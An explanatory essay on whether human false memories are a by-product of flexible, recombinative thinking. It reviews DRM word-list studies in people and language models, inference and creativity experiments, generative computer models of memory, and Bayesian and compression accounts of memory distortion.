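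The table gives the share of unlisted words that people and models wrongly accepted. The figures for de Langis and colleagues are converted from accuracy. "9B" means nine billion adjustable connections.

| Study | Who took the test | Lures accepted | Other unlisted words accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roediger and McDermott | People, after recalling the lists | 81% | 11% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
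| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| | Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Most of the disagreement is about wording. GPT-4 accepted lures about twice as often as other unlisted words, so its errors tend in the same direction as people's. But it accepted only 11.4% of lures from lists it had seen, or roughly one of the eight in each test. The students accepted most of them, about seven times GPT-4's rate, so calling both "susceptible" obscures a large difference. GPT-4 also recognised every studied word it was asked about, while the students recognised far fewer.

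Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted unrelated unlisted words just as often, about a third of the time, so its errors had nothing to do with meaning. Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest human-like error in the table, since it accepted a fifth of the lures and no other unlisted words.

Differences in procedure may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. GPT-4 had to label 48 words in one long answer, while the models in the other study judged one word at a time. Telling a model that it is a participant in a memory experiment might also encourage it to act like one. The lists are decades old and widely reprinted, so GPT-4's training text probably included descriptions of the experiment and the mistake that participants make. This exposure could lead a model to repeat the mistake or help it avoid it. New lists built around less famous lures would reduce this problem.

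Cao and colleagues also tested two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, which rejected almost every lure. They interpreted this as a weakness, saying the models "were unable to generalize" from the studied words to the lure. But rejecting "sleep" was correct. A model can identify sleep as the words' common theme and still report correctly that "sleep" was not among them. Using false memories to measure generalisation assumes that the two occur together, which anyone defending step 4 needs to show.

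None of these models is recent, and de Langis and colleagues left out models that reason before answering, because people taking the test have little time to think. Later work has so far supported the same conclusion. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues gave the lists to Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted no lures. They argue that the model's internal vectors for lures and studied words are still hard to tell apart, and that it answers correctly by checking the list. They may be right, but step 3 is about the statements a model produces, and this model's statements were correct.

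### A list that stays on the page

Models most likely score this well because they can consult the whole list while they answer, since it is still in the prompt, the text they are working from. Roediger and McDermott's students heard each word once, and would presumably also have done very well with the list in front of them. Most current models use a mechanism called attention, which keeps a set of numbers for every token in the prompt and lets the model use any of them when it computes the next token. The numbers for "bed", "rest" and the other listed words are therefore still available when the model is asked about "sleep".

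Another test by de Langis and colleagues supports this. They asked the same six models to repeat strings of random digits. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but the models repeated strings of 50 almost perfectly, as expected if the task amounts to copying.

In an experiment from September 2026, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues came close to taking the list away from the model (*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*). They used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, that combine attention with a recurrent state, which is a summary the model updates as it reads. The summary has a fixed size, so it cannot keep everything. The researchers let a model read a list, deleted either the attention store or the recurrent state, and then asked their question.

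One list was bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket, tired, night, snore, nap. With only the attention store, the models correctly answered that "sleep" had not been on the list, but with only the recurrent state, they answered that it had. False acceptances rose sharply for lures like "sleep" and stayed near zero for unrelated words, so the models weren't accepting every word. In a separate test, the models kept most of their ability to look up a particular item with only the attention store and lost all of it with only the recurrent state.

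They found a second human-like error with a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight". When the models used only the recurrent state, they accepted "sunlight", which combines a part of each, as a listed word, but they rarely accepted a compound when only one of its parts had appeared. People make the same mistake, which resembles remembering the dinner in Rome with the wrong friend.

This is the best evidence so far for a resemblance that goes beyond the output, because Afendulev and colleagues changed something inside the model and the error appeared. It fits the gist explanation well, since the lure seems familiar when only a compressed impression of the words remains. However, a model normally updates both mechanisms together, so deleting one puts it in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which could itself cause errors. The researchers addressed this problem for other tasks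 by combining the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another, and found the same division of labour, but the word-list result rests on the deletion alone. The experiment also changed the models' access to the exact words, not their inventiveness, so it supports the idea that lost detail causes false memories but neither strengthens nor weakens step 4.

Models can also make errors about text that is in their prompt. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 32 facts such as "The actor is in the airport", then asked about those facts and about false ones that paired the same people and places differently. Accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and place appeared in only one fact to 91.5% when each appeared in two. Some of the errors may have been failures to recognise true facts, because the accuracy figure combines these with false acceptances. Barman and colleagues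 found a much steeper decline when they surrounded an item in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt with similar ones. They describe retrieval as near-perfect with fewer than 100 similar items and close to zero with more than 200. Their fitted curve gives about 65% at 100 items and 8% at 200, which is still a large decline. The result comes from one small model that newer ones have overtaken.

### Facts held in the weights

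The task therefore tests models on something they are good at. When LLaMA-2 invented a citation for its description of detritivores, it had no list of papers in its prompt and had to rely on its weights, the adjustable connections that training sets. A model can't look through its weights to find the training text. It can reproduce some passages word for word because they appear so often in training, but for most facts the weights hold something more like a general impression. A model that has to produce a specific name or date from that impression is much closer to a student who heard the list once than to a model with the list in its prompt.

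In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 14,267 questions from PopQA, a public collection, and grouped the questions by how many close neighbours, or similar facts, each one had. The model answered every question with fewer than 50 neighbours correctly. Its accuracy was 25.7% on questions with 50 to 200 neighbours and 11.3% on those with more than 1,000. They interpret this as interference, in which similar memories make a particular memory harder to recall.

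That is possible, but other things could produce the same pattern. PopQA deliberately mixes famous subjects with obscure ones, and a fact among a thousand similar facts may be one that the training text rarely mentions. A perfect score is also surprising for such a small model, and may come from a small group of easy questions. Most importantly, low accuracy doesn't show what the wrong answers were. If the model is confusing neighbouring facts, as people confuse "sleep" with the words around it, its wrong answers should often be the right answers to neighbouring questions. Wrong answers unrelated to those questions would suggest another cause.

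Researchers could test the comparison more fairly by training a model on documents containing new word lists, then asking it which words were on each list. None of the documents would be in the prompt, so the model would have to rely on its weights. If it accepted the lures much more often than other unlisted words, it would be making the same error as people under roughly similar conditions. Repeating the questions with the lists in the prompt would show how many of the errors disappear when the model can read the words.

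## Tests of whether flexible thinking produces false memories

The word lists show that knowledge of meanings can mislead people, but step 2 of the argument is about recombining experiences. To support it, researchers need to find a single process that both helps people, for example by letting them work out a fact nobody told them, and makes errors more frequent when they use it. Finding that people are both inventive and error-prone would not be enough, since those traits could have separate causes.

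The mouse experiment by Lau and colleagues came close to this standard, but researchers cannot silence or activate chosen memory cells in people. Psychologists have instead looked for tasks in which people only sometimes recombine their memories. They have also compared people who do well on tests of flexible thinking with people who do badly.

Some researchers claim instead that false memories are themselves useful. In *Can False Memories Prime Problem Solutions for Healthy Older Adults*, Akhtar, Howe and Hoepstine gave word puzzles to healthy older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease. Before half of the puzzles, participants studied a word list whose lure was the answer. When they had falsely recognised the lure, they solved the puzzle more often and faster than they solved puzzles with no such list. The false memory may have helped them, or it may only have been a sign that the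 word was already on their minds. Either way, the result is not evidence for the by-product claim, which treats false memories as a drawback.

### Inferring a link between two people

Carpenter and Schacter (2017), in *Flexible Retrieval*, designed a task that people can solve by recombining two memories. They showed young adults 72 pictures of everyday scenes for ten seconds each. One picture might show a person with a toy in a room with a white couch, and a later picture a different person with the same toy in a room with a brown couch. The two people never appeared together, but a participant who remembered both scenes could infer that the toy linked them. Each participant saw 24 such pairs, along with other pictures that shared no object. Carpenter and Schacter told participants to learn who had which object, which people shared one, and what was in the background.

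A day or two later, participants took an inference test in which they saw one person and chose which of two others had shared an object with that person. Both candidates came from the study pictures, so participants couldn't find the answer by picking a familiar face. Participants also answered questions about background details, such as the colour of the couch in the first person's scene. The options were the right answer (white), the colour from the linked scene (brown) and a colour from neither (grey). They then said which set of pictures they remembered seeing that detail in. Carpenter and Schacter counted a false memory when someone chose brown and placed the brown couch in the first person's scene or in both scenes.

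Participants answered the detail questions before the inference test for half of the pairs and after it for the other half. The order matters because participants can get the inference right in two ways. They may notice the toy when it appears for the second time, think back to the first scene and store both scenes as one memory, or they may store the scenes separately and combine them only when the test requires the link. If combining scenes during study caused the false memories, they should be more common for correctly linked pairs both before and after the test. If combining them during the test was the cause, the difference should appear only afterwards. The early questions also guard against another explanation, that some pairs are easy both to link and to confuse, because such pairs would produce extra errors before the test too.

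The table shows the percentage of detail questions that produced a false memory, counting only pairs for which participants correctly remembered who had which object. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the inference test, and "linked" means that the participant made the correct inference.

| Experiment | Before, linked | Before, not linked | After, linked | After, not linked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
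| 1 (24-hour delay) | 21 | 22 | 27 | 21 |
| 2 (48-hour delay, "neither" allowed) | 22 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| 3 (30-minute gap after the inference test) | 22 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| 4 (inference test only) | 19 | 23 | 26 | 23 |

In every experiment, participants had more false memories after a correct inference than after a failed one. Before the inference test, false memories were slightly more common for the inferences that participants later failed, but the differences were not significant.

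The later experiments addressed objections to the first. In the second, participants could answer "neither" on the inference test, so fewer correct answers would have been guesses. In the third, participants spent half an hour on unrelated tasks such as simple maths before the later detail questions, and the effect remained. The test session in the first three experiments also included questions about who had which object, and recalling those pairs might have caused the errors. In the fourth experiment, Carpenter and Schacter moved these questions to the end and found the same pattern.

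Guessing cannot explain the pattern either. Someone who had forgotten the couch and picked a wrong colour at random would choose grey as often as brown. Before the test, participants chose the two kinds of wrong detail about equally often. For the pairs they went on to link, they chose the detail from the linked scene for 19% to 22% of questions and the unrelated detail for 18% to 21%. After the test, they chose the linked detail for 26% to 28% and the unrelated one for 16% to 19%. So the two scenes seem to have stayed mostly separate in memory until participants had to connect them.

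In the first experiment, correct memories also rose after a successful inference, from 17% to 23%, apparently because participants answered "unsure" less often about where they had seen a detail. A general drop in caution probably doesn't explain the increase in false memories, because participants should then also have reported more grey couches than they did.

These are good experiments, but each had only 24 participants in the main analysis. If the true difference is about as large as the ones Carpenter and Schacter measured, an experiment of that size would detect it roughly two times in three, so detecting it in all four experiments involved some luck. A larger replication by another group would be valuable.

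The comparison with failed inferences is also hard to interpret, because participants who failed may have recombined memories just as actively but connected the wrong two people. They might then have mixed in details from the wrong person's scene, which the questions were not designed to detect. The experiments therefore support the claim that combining two related scenes to draw a correct inference tends to mix up their details. They give less support to the broader claim that people who recombine memories more freely make more errors overall.

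The experiments also don't show that people mix up scenes only at the time of the test. Carpenter and Schacter point out that participants saw each scene only once. With repeated viewings, people are more likely to link the scenes while learning them, which could also produce false memories. Those false memories would still be a by-product of a useful process, but not the one Carpenter and Schacter identified.

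### Imagining the future and practising recall

The benefit that the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis emphasises is imagining future events, not inferring that two people share a toy. Carpenter and Schacter consider the recombination involved in the two "quite similar", but the experiments do not test this. In *Linking creativity and false memory*, Thakral, Devitt and colleagues (2021) describe two earlier word-list experiments that are more directly relevant.

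In the first, Dewhurst, Anderson and colleagues (2016) varied what people did while they studied the lists. People falsely recalled and recognised more lures after thinking about how the words might be used in a future situation that needed planning than after rating the words for pleasantness. This difference alone is weak evidence that imagining the future matters, because planning also gives people more reason to think about the words together than rating each one separately does. Someone who plans a camping trip around "bed", "blanket" and "tired" may well think of sleep. But planning also led to more false memories than relating the words to a past event, which places them in a scenario as well. This suggests that something about imagining the future adds to the error, though planning could still do so by bringing more related words to mind, without anyone recombining memories of particular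 events.

In the second experiment, Thakral and colleagues (2019) used a short exercise in which people practise recalling specific details of a past event. Other studies from Schacter's group had found that this exercise leads people to imagine future events in more detail and think of more uses for an object. In the 2019 experiment, it also made people recall more lures, but not more of the words they had studied. If people falsely remember lures because they rely on gist, practice with details might be expected to reduce the error. The exercise probably didn't just encourage people to write down more words of any kind, because they would then have written down more correct ones too. So the same exercise appears to increase both a benefit and an error, as the by-product claim predicts, although different studies measured the two.

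Ahmed, Pauly-Takacs and Abraham (2023) cast some doubt on the benefit in *Evaluating the effects of episodic and semantic memory induction procedures*. They tested several new exercises for prompting memory of events or general knowledge in younger and older adults. Across three experiments, they found no clear evidence that either kind of exercise had a specific role in helping people think of creative uses for objects. Their exercises differed from the original one, so this was not an exact replication. But if the benefit depends on the precise form of the exercise, the exercise is less likely to work by strengthening a general ability to recombine memories.

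Thakral and colleagues report a 2020 experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt the hippocampus. People then gave fewer details when they imagined a future event, and they thought of fewer uses for objects. This is evidence that the two abilities have something in common. If such pulses also reduced false memories, that would be the closest human equivalent to the mouse experiment.

### Do people with more ideas have more false memories?

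Other researchers have compared people to see whether those who are better at flexible thinking have more false memories, as one might expect if recombining memories causes errors. Psychologists usually measure two kinds of creative thinking. In a test of divergent thinking, people list as many uses as they can for an object such as a brick. In a test of convergent thinking, they look for the single word that goes with three others, such as "bath" for "room", "blood" and "salts".

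Dewhurst, Thorley and colleagues (2011) gave 55 people tests of convergent and divergent thinking, along with a word-list memory test. People who solved more of the convergent puzzles falsely recognised more lures, which are related words that were not on the list, but people who did better at divergent thinking did not. The link with convergent thinking can be explained simply, without any recombination of events. A puzzle with the words "room", "blood" and "salts" is much like a list containing "bed", "rest" and "tired". Someone who readily thinks of associated words will solve the puzzle by thinking of "bath", and will also think of "sleep" in response to the list and wrongly remember it as one of the words.

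Later papers, including *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task*, have repeated the finding that convergent thinking goes with false memories and divergent thinking does not. But Dewhurst and colleagues had scored only how original people's ideas were. Thakral and colleagues suspected that the number of ideas would matter more, because the recall exercise had increased that number without making the ideas more original.

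The researchers ran two online experiments and analysed data from 52 people in each. Participants studied eight word lists and later picked out the words they remembered from a grid of 32. They had eight minutes to type uses for a brick and another eight to solve 24 convergent-thinking puzzles. The researchers rated the originality of the uses and calculated a separate quantity score, which combined the number of uses, how many were appropriate, how many categories they covered and how detailed they were.

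The table gives each score's correlation with false recognition of lures. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

| Score | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity of ideas | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Originality of ideas | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Convergent thinking | 0.59 | 0.28 |

When researchers calculate many correlations, some will look real by chance, so Thakral and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold. Both correlations with quantity met it. The 0.30 correlation with originality did not, and the 0.17 correlation was not significant even by the ordinary standard. In the second experiment, participants also had to recall the words without seeing them. False recall correlated with quantity at 0.37, which did not meet the stricter threshold.

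The two correlations with quantity are very similar, but the samples are too small to estimate them precisely. With 52 people, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.68. Other results changed between experiments. When the researchers used all three scores together to predict false recognition, only convergent thinking mattered in the first experiment and only quantity in the second, so it is hard to say which kind of thinking is responsible.

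Someone with a high quantity score, such as a person who types 20 uses for a brick, may be better at recombining memories or may just be less fussy about what counts as a use. A less fussy person might also accept more words on a memory test, which would include more of the words they had studied as well as more lures. Quantity correlated positively with correct recognition, at 0.35 and 0.27, but neither correlation passed the stricter threshold, so the explanation remains open.

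The group published a follow-up in 2023 with three more online experiments. The link between number of ideas and false memory appeared again in the two experiments that tested for it. The researchers also asked people to solve social problems, for instance by listing steps that would help a woman find her lost watch. In the first experiment, people who listed more useful steps had more false recall (a correlation of 0.41) but not reliably more false recognition (0.16). In the second, a similar task about everyday plans, such as organising a day out with friends, had no reliable link with false memory. In the third, people did the everyday task straight after the social problems, and both tasks were linked to false recall and false recognition.

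The researchers suggest that the social problems got people into the habit of imagining events, which carried over to the everyday plans. That may be right, but the researchers had to adjust their explanation to fit changing results. They also excluded about half of the 311 participants, 100 of them for admitting to writing down words or looking up answers. Excluding those 100 was sensible, but some of the remaining participants may have cheated without admitting it.

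### More people and more memory tests

A larger study found less support for a link between flexible thinking and false memories. *Are Creative People More Susceptible to False Memory?*, a preprint (a paper shared before peer review), reports on 334 people, 196 younger adults and 138 older adults. They took four memory tests and listed uses for two objects, so the researchers could check whether the link depended on a particular test.

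The link between flexible thinking and false memory depended on the test. People with more ideas had more false recognition on only one of the four memory tests and for only one of the two objects, and this link held only among younger adults. The researchers also used latent variable analysis, which estimates what several tests have in common and sets aside the peculiarities of each one. If flexible thinking and false memory shared a general process, this analysis should have shown the link more clearly, but the link did not generalise across the tests.

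Younger adults who came up with more original ideas were less susceptible to false memories, which is the opposite of what the by-product claim might lead one to expect. This is a problem for the view that creativity leads to false memories, because originality is closer than the number of ideas to what most people mean by creativity. Thakral and colleagues can reply that they had never found a reliable link with originality. But then their view is about producing many ideas, and it gives little reason to think that people with better ideas have worse memories.

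The nearest thing to a reply is a March 2026 conference abstract, although it does not mention the preprint. In *Age-related differences in the relationship between creative thinking and false memory*, Thakral, Picado and colleagues (2026) gave the word-list test and the uses test to younger and older adults. They too found that false recognition was associated with divergent thinking only in the younger group. False recall, however, was associated with it in both groups, which suggests that recall tests may be a better place to look for a general link. The abstract covers only the word-list test, so it doesn't address the main difficulty the preprint raises, which is that the link disappears on most other tests.

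The difference between age groups might come from the creativity test. *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* reports that younger and older adults do about equally well on the uses test but draw on different abilities. Younger adults seem to rely on controlling how they search their knowledge, while older adults rely more on reasoning speed and the ability to suppress unwanted responses. If the test does explain the difference, the lack of a link in older adults is only weak evidence against the by-product claim, but a high score on the uses test is also not a simple measure of how flexibly someone recombines memories.

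False memories also come in different kinds. In *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, younger adults who made more errors on the word-list test were no more likely to adopt misleading information about an event, but they were more likely to make conjunction errors, in which people accept a new combination of familiar parts. This link could support the by-product claim, because conjunction errors look very much like faulty recombination. However, the researchers suspect that the link reflects how readily people answer "old", because people who wrongly accepted completely new items on one of these two tests also tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.47. The same explanation could account for some of the correlations with quantity of ideas.

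### Errors within a person and differences between people

The preprint's results don't necessarily contradict Carpenter and Schacter's. Carpenter and Schacter compared what happened when the same people succeeded or failed at combining particular memories, while the studies of creativity tested whether people who scored higher on one test also scored higher on another. Recombination could cause errors in everyone without making creative people more error-prone, because people also differ in how well they catch their mistakes.

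Recombining memories can cause false memories even when a study finds no connection between how much people recombine and how often they misremember. Suppose that recombining memories gives one person 10 false details in a week, and she notices half of them, which leaves her with five false memories. Another person recombines twice as much and gets 20 false details, but he notices three-quarters of them, so he also ends up with five. A researcher who compared the two would find no connection, although either of them would have more false memories if they recombined more without checking any better. If the second person noticed 90% of his false details, he would have only two false memories, fewer than the first person, even though he recombines more.

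Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way. *Investigating the cognitive correlates of semantic and perceptual false memory* (2025) describes tests of 211 younger and 152 older adults. People who were better at telling similar meanings or similar images apart had fewer false memories, as did people who did better on tests of frontal functioning, the abilities that depend on the front of the brain. Together, these abilities accounted for 37% of the variation in false memory among younger adults and 40% among older adults. The abilities overlapped so much that the researchers could not say which mattered. They also did not test whether original thinkers are stronger in these abilities, so these abilities are only a possible explanation of the preprint's result.

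The inference experiments deserve more weight than the correlations in judging the by-product claim, even though they had fewer participants. They compare each person with themselves, distinguish errors before an inference from errors after it, and measure the kind of mistake that recombination should produce. Even perfectly consistent correlations could not establish the claim, because people who list many uses for a brick may differ from others in many ways. The weak results in the preprint don't refute the claim for the same reason, but they do count against a broader idea often paired with it, that inventive people must put up with unreliable memories.

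In the inference experiments, participants had false memories for about 27% of the detail questions after a correct inference, compared with about 21% before the inference test. Recombination during the test would therefore account for roughly a fifth of the errors after a correct inference, even in a task that Carpenter and Schacter designed to produce them. Guessing, forgetting and confusion during study could account for the rest. Outside the laboratory, people also misremember because someone has misled them or because they fill a gap with what usually happens. A memory system that kept only a compressed version of events would also make mistakes, even if it never recombined them. Step 2 is therefore plausible for errors in which people mix up related events, but it goes well beyond the evidence if applied to human memory errors in general.

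## A computer model of memory that remembers by generating

Researchers can change one part of a computer model of memory and leave the rest alone, which they can't do in a person. This makes it easier to find out why memory errors occur. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a model in which one network both rebuilds old events and makes up new ones. It reproduces several well-known human errors, and the way it does so suggests that they are mainly a by-product of saving storage space.

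### A fast store and a slow learner

The model has a fast store, representing the hippocampus, and a generative network, representing the cortex (the brain's outer layer). The store can keep an event after a single exposure, while the network slowly learns what events have in common. In most of the simulations, each event was a small computer-drawn picture of a coloured object in a room.

Spens and Burgess put 10,000 pictures into the store. They then fed it random noise, and each time it produced one of the pictures. This imitates replay, in which patterns of activity from earlier experiences recur in the hippocampus during rest. They trained the generative network on 10,000 replayed pictures and tested its recall with pictures in which they had set a tenth of the values to zero. The network filled in the missing values.

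The store is a modern Hopfield network, a type of network that completes a damaged pattern by comparing it with the patterns it holds. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, give the condition for where such a network settles. Written as a single step of retrieval, the store replaces the cue x with a weighted average of its patterns:

new x = Σ p_μ ξ_μ, where p_μ = exp(β x·ξ_μ) / Σ exp(β x·ξ_ν)

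Here ξ_μ is stored pattern number μ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all stored patterns ν. The cue and the patterns are vectors, and the dot product x·ξ_μ, also used in cosine similarity, measures how well the cue matches each pattern. The setting β controls how strongly the weights p_μ favour the best match. The store repeats the step until x stops changing.

Suppose the store holds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cue is (0.6, 0.4). With β at 20, the value Spens and Burgess used, the first pattern gets 98% of the weight in the first step and nearly all of it in the second, so the store returns (1, 0). With β at 1, the weights are 55% and 45%, and further steps lead to (0.5, 0.5), a blend of the two memories. A language model uses the same formula, with 1/T in place of β, to turn scores into token probabilities. Its attention mechanism weights the tokens in a prompt in much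 the same way.

The generative network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder reduces a picture of about 12,000 numbers to a code of 20 numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and the decoder works from values drawn at random from those ranges. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

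loss = D(x, x̂) + w · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, D, is the average difference between the original picture x and the rebuilt picture x̂. In the second term, z is the code, q(z|x) is the range of codes that the encoder assigns to x, and p(z) is a fixed bell curve. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the range differs from the curve. For one latent variable with mean m and variance v, and a curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence equals ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v), which is zero only when m is 0 and v is 1. The weight w sets how much the second term counts, and Spens and Burgess kept it at 1 in their main results.

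The first term rewards accurate copies. The second packs the codes for all the pictures into one region, so that a new code from that region also produces a sensible picture, which lets the network imagine. Spens and Burgess made new rooms by choosing codes at random and by moving in small steps from one real room's code to another's. They could also subtract one room's code from another's and add the difference to a third, for example to change a cylinder into a sphere.

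Spens and Burgess designed remembering and imagining to share a decoder in this model, so the model cannot be evidence for step 1. It is more informative about step 2, because they did not program in most of the errors.

### Errors that make memories more typical

When Spens and Burgess trained a network on handwritten digits, its copies of each digit resembled one another more than the originals did. The network tended to reproduce an odd-looking 4 as a more ordinary 4.

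Similarly, people often remember a picture with an unusually close view as wider than it was, and one with an unusually distant view as closer, though researchers still debate when this happens. Spens and Burgess gave the network images of rooms that they had zoomed in or out, and it shifted them towards the usual view, shrinking the object in close-ups and enlarging it in distant views. The human study they used for comparison asked people whether a picture looked closer or further away than they remembered, whereas Spens and Burgess measured the object's size. The results therefore match in the direction and general pattern of the error.

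In an extended version of the model, the store keeps the latent code and only those pixels that the generative network predicted badly, instead of whole pictures. To recall a picture, the network generates a typical scene from the code, and the model overwrites part of it with the saved pixels. Spens and Burgess suggest that a memory of a day at the beach might similarly combine the concepts "beach" and "sea" with the melody of an unfamiliar song. Because even a new memory relies partly on a general code, this version makes errors immediately, as people do with word lists.

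Spens and Burgess first trained a network on counts of how often each word appeared in simple stories, then tested the model on 20 such lists. The model often recalled the critical lure, but not always. It also forgot some of the listed words and added others, such as "vet" for the list about doctors. Longer lists made it more likely to recall the lure, as they do in people, but Spens and Burgess describe the resemblance as qualitative. Their set-up also made the error likely, because the store kept an exact label for each list but no exact record of any word. The memory therefore had no way to distinguish a listed word from one that merely fitted the list.

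Another simulation was even less of a test, because its setup nearly guaranteed the result. In an old experiment, people who had been told what kind of object to expect in an ambiguous sketch later drew it to look more like that object. To simulate this, Spens and Burgess stored a blurred shape together with the code for either a cube or a sphere, and the model recalled whichever one the code specified.

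The most informative setting is the threshold that decides which pixels count as badly predicted. At a threshold of zero, the store keeps every pixel that the network gets even slightly wrong, and recall is perfect. As the threshold rises, the store keeps fewer pixels and recall becomes more typical and less accurate. The generative network is the same at every setting, so storing more pixels makes recall more accurate without reducing the number of rooms the model can imagine. A brain with limited space might still have to accept the errors, but Spens and Burgess did not simulate a limit on the store's capacity, so the model does not show how severe that limit would be.

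The argument that flexible memory loses detail is stronger when the store's record has gone and only the generative network remains. A plain-language account of the work, also titled *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, explains that absorbing memories into a general model lets people use them more flexibly but "comes at the cost of unique details". This version of the by-product claim is true of the generative network alone, but a system that also keeps the original record can have both flexibility and unique details.

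Spens and Burgess also make a prediction about patients that could connect the errors to imagination. They cite evidence that people with hippocampal damage are less prone than others to remember a wider view than they saw. If the decoder runs through the hippocampal region, as the model proposes, these patients' memories should also drift less towards the typical in other ways. That result would link the errors to the system that constructs scenes, but it would not show that recombining separate events causes them, because the network can make a picture more typical without mixing it with another particular picture.

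### Stories rebuilt by a language model

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) extends the idea from pictures to stories. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. In their account, the hippocampus retrieves a compressed memory instead of a full document, and the cortex uses it to generate the story.

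Mistral 7B, a small language model, represented the cortex. To store a story, the researchers used another network to turn its gist into a single vector, which took up the space of one token in Mistral's prompt. They then split the story into phrases and measured how surprising each phrase was, given the gist, using perplexity. Perplexity is exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability that the model gave each token. If every token in a phrase had a probability of 1/8, the phrase's perplexity would be 8. They stored the gist and the most surprising phrases.

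One story was about a girl's visit to an aquarium. The store kept the story's gist and the detail that she napped on the way. Mistral rebuilt a similar story from these but added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which was not in the original.

The researchers compared five ways of recalling 500 short stories. Mistral either made up a continuation with no stored memory, or worked from the gist alone, the gist with one surprising phrase, the gist with three such phrases, or the full text. Recall generally became more accurate as the stored memory grew. Mistral wrote the recalled story each time, so, as with the pictures, the gain in accuracy came from storing more and did not require a less inventive model.

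To imitate the slow transfer of memories to the cortex, the researchers trained Mistral on its own reconstructions. This adds a second round of errors, and they call the result an "approximation of an approximation". In one original story, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. The version recalled from the gist alone added that she got lost on the way to the office, and this detail was still there late in training. In ratings by another language model, real autobiographical memories became less specific and detailed over months. The simulated memories changed in the same direction, but as Mistral learned new stories, it forgot old ones faster than people would.

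The researchers also trained separate copies of Mistral on Wikipedia articles about health, sport, politics, nature or the universe, and then trained each copy on the Native American tale that Bartlett had used. The copy trained on health articles produced a version in which a doctor bandages a man's wound, and the copy trained on sport produced one in which the men play football. Because only the earlier training differed between copies, this is good evidence that it shaped these errors. Higher temperatures added more new words, but some distortion remained even when the program always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot be the only source of the errors.

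The same kind of network can also infer things that no single memory contains. Spens and Burgess trained GPT-2, an older language model, on routes through small made-up maps. From the memories "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef" and "ef WEST gh", it could infer that ab lies north of gh. It did better with both memories in its prompt than with one, and better than the store or the network did alone. This resembles the task in which Carpenter and Schacter's participants linked two people through a shared toy. However, Spens and Burgess stored the routes in full for these tests and did not check whether a correct inference made later recall of the routes worse. The model has therefore shown a benefit and a drawback only in separate simulations, and it has not reproduced the evidence that best supports step 2.

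### Errors from compression and from good guessing

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, distinguish three explanations of systematic memory errors. The oldest is that the errors are failures of an unreliable system. Another is that they are by-products of useful abilities such as generalisation or creativity. The third, from Bayesian accounts, is that some distortions help even when the only goal is accurate recall, because general knowledge can correct a poor memory.

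A simple example shows how the Bayesian account works. Someone has seen many sticks with an average length of 10 cm and a variance of 4. Their memory of one stick is noisy, with an error variance of 4, and it reads 14 cm. If both the lengths and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

estimate = average + [variance of lengths / (variance of lengths + variance of errors)] × (reading − average)

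This gives 10 + (4/8) × (14 − 10) = 12 cm. The estimate is always halfway between the reading and the average length, so recall is biased towards the average. But the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true length, falls from 4 to 2.

Unusual sticks don't share in the benefit, as the table shows.

| True length | Average recalled length | Mean squared error, reading alone | Mean squared error, best estimate |
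| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cm | 10 cm | 4 | 1 |
| 12 cm | 11 cm | 4 | 2 |
| 14 cm | 12 cm | 4 | 5 |
| All lengths | 10 cm | 4 | 2 |

For a stick that really is 14 cm long, the best estimate is on average worse than the reading alone. The method is still best overall because such sticks are rare. Saving badly predicted details, as Spens and Burgess's extended model does, would help most in these cases.

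In this example, a person who never pictured the future would still recall sticks more accurately by taking the average into account. So a useful process can systematically distort memory without the distortion being a by-product of imagination.

The Bayesian account doesn't specify what the brain should store. Nagy and colleagues address this with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that loses information. An efficient system minimises D + wR, where D is the expected distortion of what it recalls, R is the amount of information it stores, and w is the weight given to storage relative to distortion. They propose that people use their knowledge of the world to compress experiences, and they simulate this with a variational autoencoder. Their account predicts that experienced chess players should have an advantage in remembering positions from real games, which fit what they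 have learned, but not randomly shuffled positions.

Some evidence suggests that people's memory errors depend on compression. In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, when compression was stronger, memories were more gist-like and people were more likely to mistake a similar new picture for one they had studied. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* applies the same trade-off to visual working memory, which holds information for immediate use. Imagining the future has no obvious role in working memory errors.

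Compression and imagination are still connected through the KL term in a variational autoencoder, which represents R, the amount of information stored, and also makes new codes decode into sensible pictures. Giving this term more weight makes memories less accurate and may, up to a point, make invention easier. Researchers could test for a trade-off by varying w and measuring both recall and the quality of invented pictures. Any trade-off they found would apply to the generative network, not to a system that also saved what the network got wrong.

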